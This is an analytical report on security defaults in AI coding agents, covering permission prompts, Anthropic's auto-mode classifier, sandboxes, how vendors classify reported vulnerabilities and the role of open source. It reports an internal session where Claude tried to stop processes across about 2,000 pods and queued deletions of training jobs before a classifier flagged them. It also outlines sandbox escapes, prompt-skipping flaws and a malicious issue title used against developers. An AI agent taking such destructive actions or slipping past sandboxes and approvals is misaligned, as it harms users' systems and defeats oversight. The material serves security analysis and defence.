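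A looser default can stop more harmful actions overall if fewer users abandon it. If a strict default stops 90% of harmful actions but 40% of users switch to a mode that stops none, it stops 54% across all users. A looser default that stops 80%, and that only 10% of users abandon, would stop 72%. The argument depends on how many users abandon a default because of its prompts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published that number.

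OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reduce permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe "large productivity costs" and complain that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to make a trivial web request. They add that the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

Careful developers skip prompts too. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate a bad habit.

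According to Anthropic, its customer Gusto, a payroll company, also changed its default to auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But the figure shows only that the classifier intervenes, because it does not separate dangerous actions from harmless ones blocked by mistake.

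Users disliked prompts long before August 2026, but Claude Code kept them as its default until then, so impatience doesn't explain the timing very well. By August, Anthropic also had a reviewer it trusted and test results to justify the switch. Anthropic staff had told Willison in July that almost everyone in the company was using auto mode.

Vendors also made some changes despite users' impatience. Google's April fix gave maintainers extra work. Gemini CLI still prompted for each tool call by default in July, although its users are presumably no more patient than those of other agents.

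Users' impatience may have its clearest effect when someone proposes tightening a default. OpenAI's reviewer cited approval fatigue when closing Mindgard's report about trust that outlasts the files it was granted for. An OpenCode maintainer rejected a proposal for a stricter server because it would break existing workflows. In both cases, the vendor knew of a safer option and decided that users would find it too annoying.

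### Competition and long unattended runs

An agent that waits for approval can't work overnight. When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it said auto mode makes models such as Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro, for example, has research agents work through the night and return finished code changes by morning.

Anthropic reported that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. But auto mode was still optional when Anthropic collected the figure, so the most productive developers may have been the first to choose it. Developers can also ship more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones. The claim is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to sell auto mode as a productivity gain than that auto mode makes developers more productive.

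On the same day, Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the extra tokens that the classifier uses. This helps safety because a charge would have given people a reason to prefer bypass mode, which uses no classifier. It also removed an obvious complaint about the new default, which would otherwise have raised people's usage without their choosing it. Anthropic gave up revenue to do this, so it evidently wanted the new default to succeed.

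Anthropic gave individuals and teams one week's notice of the change. It gave enterprise and API customers about seven weeks, explaining that administrators needed time to review it. The longer notice seems more like a concession to customers who expect to control such settings themselves than a safety measure, since Anthropic reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

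The announcement also included the commissioned comparison with Codex, in which Claude Code did much better. It tested reviewed modes and bypass modes but not manual approval, so it could not show that auto mode was safer than the default it replaced, although other tests in the announcement addressed that question. Its main use was to make Claude Code look safer than Codex.

Anthropic had reason to worry about losing developers to Codex. Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback* that many were switching from Claude Code because OpenAI had improved Codex for longer and more complex tasks. Switching is also fairly easy. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex can import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate the settings.

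In September 2025, OpenAI announced both a reduction of Codex's approval choices to three and a new model that it described as able to work independently through long, complex tasks. The new approval choices suited that kind of work.

An agent's mistakes can do more damage in longer runs. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's servers run software. Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A vendor that wants agents to run for hours therefore needs a check that works while the user is away.

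Competition doesn't always favour looser defaults, though. Codex gained those developers while keeping its sandbox on and its network off. Its customers include large companies such as Cisco, Nvidia and Rakuten, which had rolled it out to their developers (Fortune, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Fortune that the product still needed significant work on security and managed deployments before it could become a standard agent for businesses. Strong limits are a selling point for such buyers. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents the sandbox to developers as a way to run commands "with limits you control".

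Hall mentions in *PSA* that OpenAI also kept its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 out of the looser auto mode at one point as an extra precaution, but does not say when or for how long.

Competition explains why vendors want agents to run for longer, but it doesn't determine whether they allow this with a sandbox, a reviewer or no safeguard at all.

### What counts as a vulnerability

A researcher may describe a flaw that the vendor regards as normal behaviour. Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group studied this problem in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Before the research, according to *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), it was hard to tell whether an attack exploited a real vulnerability or used the agent as its makers intended.

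Plaskett works out the boundary largely from what vendors have fixed. If a project can run code before the user accepts the trust dialog, vendors treat that as a vulnerability. Claude Code had such a flaw on Windows until v2.1.90. Once the user has trusted the project, vendors have mostly fixed three kinds of problem:

- commands that escape the sandbox
- actions that skip a prompt the user should have seen
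- changes to sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings

Plaskett does not hold vendors responsible for harm in a bypass mode, because they have documented the risk. He holds users responsible for the environment in which the agent runs, and vendors responsible for protecting files outside the project and making the sandbox and network limits work. Mitchell (2026) notes in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* that the same action can be normal inside a trusted project and a serious problem in a project the user has not yet trusted.

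A vendor's choice of default affects which flaws count as vulnerabilities. Cursor's desktop editor has its trust dialog off by default, so a project that runs code when opened doesn't bypass any decision the user made. An agent with few restrictions, such as Pi, also gives attackers few to bypass, so it could have fewer recorded vulnerabilities than a stricter agent and still be more dangerous to use carelessly.

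Plaskett lists nine flaws in Claude Code and one in Codex that let prompts be skipped. Claude Code relied mainly on prompts by default, while Codex relied on its sandbox, so a skipped prompt mattered more in Claude Code and researchers had more reason to look for such flaws there. The counts therefore don't show that Claude Code was nine times weaker.

Vendors also disagree about the same kind of flaw. In July 2026, security researchers disclosed that several coding tools on Windows could run a program supplied by the project in place of a genuine tool with the same name. Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026) lists these responses:

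| Product | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro | Accepted as a vulnerability, scored 8.8 and fixed in v0.11 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Accepted with a bounty and a CVE number, then downgraded to low severity |
| Gemini CLI | Acknowledged, with no date for a fix |
| Codex | Closed as "Not Applicable" |

Amazon assigned a severity score to, and fixed, a type of flaw that OpenAI did not accept as a vulnerability. A high score therefore partly reflects the vendor's decision to take responsibility, so it is harder to treat the score as the cause of a fix. Hyrax sells a code-review product and has an interest in making the vendors look slow, but the differences between the vendors' responses do not depend on Hyrax's opinion.

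A vendor that rejects a vulnerability report may still change its product. Anthropic refused to treat GhostApproval as a vulnerability, yet Claude Code had begun to warn about symbolic links in February. According to Hyrax, Anthropic says this warning came before Wiz's report. If so, Anthropic tightened the product without having received an outside report or accepted that there was a vulnerability.

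OpenAI may have done something similar. Plaskett's list of sandbox escapes includes a public code change to Codex that blocks escapes through Docker Desktop on a Mac. By one account, OpenAI had classed Pillar Security's Docker finding as informational. It is unclear whether the code change addresses the same finding, but OpenAI was blocking this kind of escape.

The vendor's classification of a report probably affects the public record more than the code. A vendor that rejects a report may still quietly improve the code or may leave it unchanged, and users have no advisory to check.

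### Staff and money

The report about OpenCode's server sat for weeks in an unmonitored inbox. In January, the maintainer thdxr wrote that usage had grown rapidly and that the team was "overwhelmed with issues". The developers were meeting advisers that week about better handling of reports, funding for a bug bounty programme and security audits.

Others in the discussion disagreed about whether this would help. One objected that audits would not stop the team from adding another serious flaw the next day, and recommended training the staff in secure design instead. Another, who had helped run a bounty programme, estimated that 95% of the reports were worthless. A small team that offers money may therefore receive more reports than it can read, unless it also pays someone to sort them.

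Large companies can afford to pay bounties for security reports. The reports that led Google to change Gemini CLI's headless default came through its bounty programme, and OpenAI paid a bounty for Pillar's finding about safe commands. The money helped by making it more likely that someone competent would read the reports.

Adnan Khan found a flaw in Cline's issue-sorting workflow and made it public after nobody replied to his attempts to report it privately. According to his timeline, quoted in a reply to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, he submitted a private report on 1 January 2026, sent emails that day, a week later and again in February, and tried to message Cline's chief executive. He published the finding on 9 February.

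Open-source projects in general are receiving more security reports. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, who says that the project received about 20 security disclosures through GitHub in its first ten years and that AI agents now find flaws much faster. A team that could manage two reports a year may have to change how it works.

Limited staff can also keep a project from adding protection. A sandbox takes several thousand lines of code, and Aider's volunteers made only 18 code changes between April and July 2026. Over the same period, Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million.

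But money does not explain which defaults a vendor chooses. Google and Anthropic can afford sandboxes and have built them, yet both leave them off by default. Google also had the staff to notice that headless runs trusted every folder, and it had deliberately designed them that way. Hermes, one of the largest agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has no sandbox of its own. Its developers wrote a 3,200-line module for approving commands and put much of their effort into detecting hostile text.

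A vendor's resources seem to affect how fast it responds more than which default it chooses. OpenCode's developers fixed the server quickly once they knew about the problem, and they cited compatibility, not a lack of staff, as their reason for delaying a stricter default.

### What changed between April and July 2026

Barbaste and colleagues had examined eight agents in April 2026, so in July they could look for changes in the source code over about ninety days, including changes that never had an advisory.

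They found that Gemini CLI's releases in this period focused mainly on policy and supply-chain hardening. Their examples are stricter loading of `.env` files in headless mode, checks on shell commands against a list of allowed tools, and checks on where an installed skill can put its files. Skills are packages of instructions for an agent, often written by strangers.

The changes to `.env` files and shell commands match the two faults in Google's April advisory, so a disclosed vulnerability explains part of this hardening. It does not obviously explain the checks on skills. Barbaste and colleagues do not measure what share of the code changes concerned security, so "dominated" is their judgement from reading the releases.

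The comparison also shows that developers copy each other quickly. In April, only Claude Code used a model to review approvals, but by July Codex did too. Read-only planning modes spread from two to all four of the agents made by model companies. Hermes's developers credit Codex in code comments for the idea behind an optional reviewer that approves commands. A company can adopt a feature this way without having had an incident of its own, which may explain some of the changes in the table with no known cause.

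Plaskett found that a vulnerability in one agent often appeared in another because their developers had made similar design choices. Timing is therefore less reliable evidence that an incident at one vendor led another to change its defaults. OpenAI may have tightened unattended Codex runs in November after reading about the mistake in Gemini CLI, or its engineers may have found the same mistake independently because they had built the feature in much the same way.

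Some rules moved from the model's instructions into the program's settings. Codex's newer instructions no longer tell the model not to commit code, and feature flags (switches the vendor controls) now serve that purpose. Mistral Vibe's developers deleted a similar rule that said never to commit. A setting is more reliable than an instruction if the program enforces it. But if a vendor removes the instruction without adding an enforced setting, the agent may do more than before, and users are unlikely to notice a change in the model's instructions.

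The comparison has important gaps. Barbaste and colleagues added OpenCode, Pi and Hermes only in July, so their study can't show whether the most permissive agents were becoming stricter. They had only the March copy of Claude Code, and the study period ended before August, the busiest month in the table.

Source code rarely shows why vendors made a choice. Barbaste and colleagues discuss whether vendors had followed Anthropic's published design advice, and they caution that a design matching the advice does not prove the advice caused it. Finding out would require interviewing the engineers. The same caution applies to security defaults.

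### Whether open source matters

Public code makes flaws easier to find. Plaskett could read the code for Codex's sandbox and tools instead of relying on the model's descriptions, which sometimes included tools that did not exist. Pillar, Mindgard and other researchers can read the code too, as can attackers. Willison describes a website that began receiving attack probes within about ten minutes, apparently because automated programs were monitoring public repositories for signs of new flaws. A public fix can therefore alert attackers before most users have installed it.

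Publishing the source code did not prevent the worst defaults. Anyone could have read the code that started OpenCode's server without a password, or the code behind Gemini CLI's automatic trust in headless runs. Each default lasted until a researcher examined it closely and reported the problem.

Users can also object to a default in public. In *CLI*, an October 2026 request on Codex's GitHub page, Yihua-Liu-1997 asks OpenAI not to start a persistent, self-updating background program by default, or at least to ask the user once before doing so. A customer of a closed product could make the same complaint, but because Codex is open source, other users can check the claim in the code and propose a change.

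If an open-source project refuses to make a default safer, someone else can publish a modified version that does, as barrersoftware did with OpenCode's server. This mostly helps people who already know about the problem.

The licence does not predict how strict the defaults are. Codex, OpenCode and Pi are all open source, but Codex has the strictest limits on commands of the agents compared here, while the other two are among the most permissive. Proprietary agents vary as well. Plaskett reports that Cursor's desktop editor turns on its sandbox by default on a Mac, while Claude Code leaves its sandbox off.

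Open code also shows when a default changed better than it shows why. The removal of Codex's "untrusted" policy, for example, is easy to date but has no stated reason. Plaskett's examples of fixed flaws in Codex link to code changes, while those for Claude Code mostly link to security advisories. Someone who counted only advisories would miss the Codex fixes.

Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source private but published a long explanation of its August switch, with usage figures, test results and commercial claims. Outsiders therefore know more about the reasons for that change than for most changes to the open-source agents. They still depend on what Anthropic chooses to explain. When it reversed the default for some headless runs in October, Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog, and outsiders could not look for one in the code.
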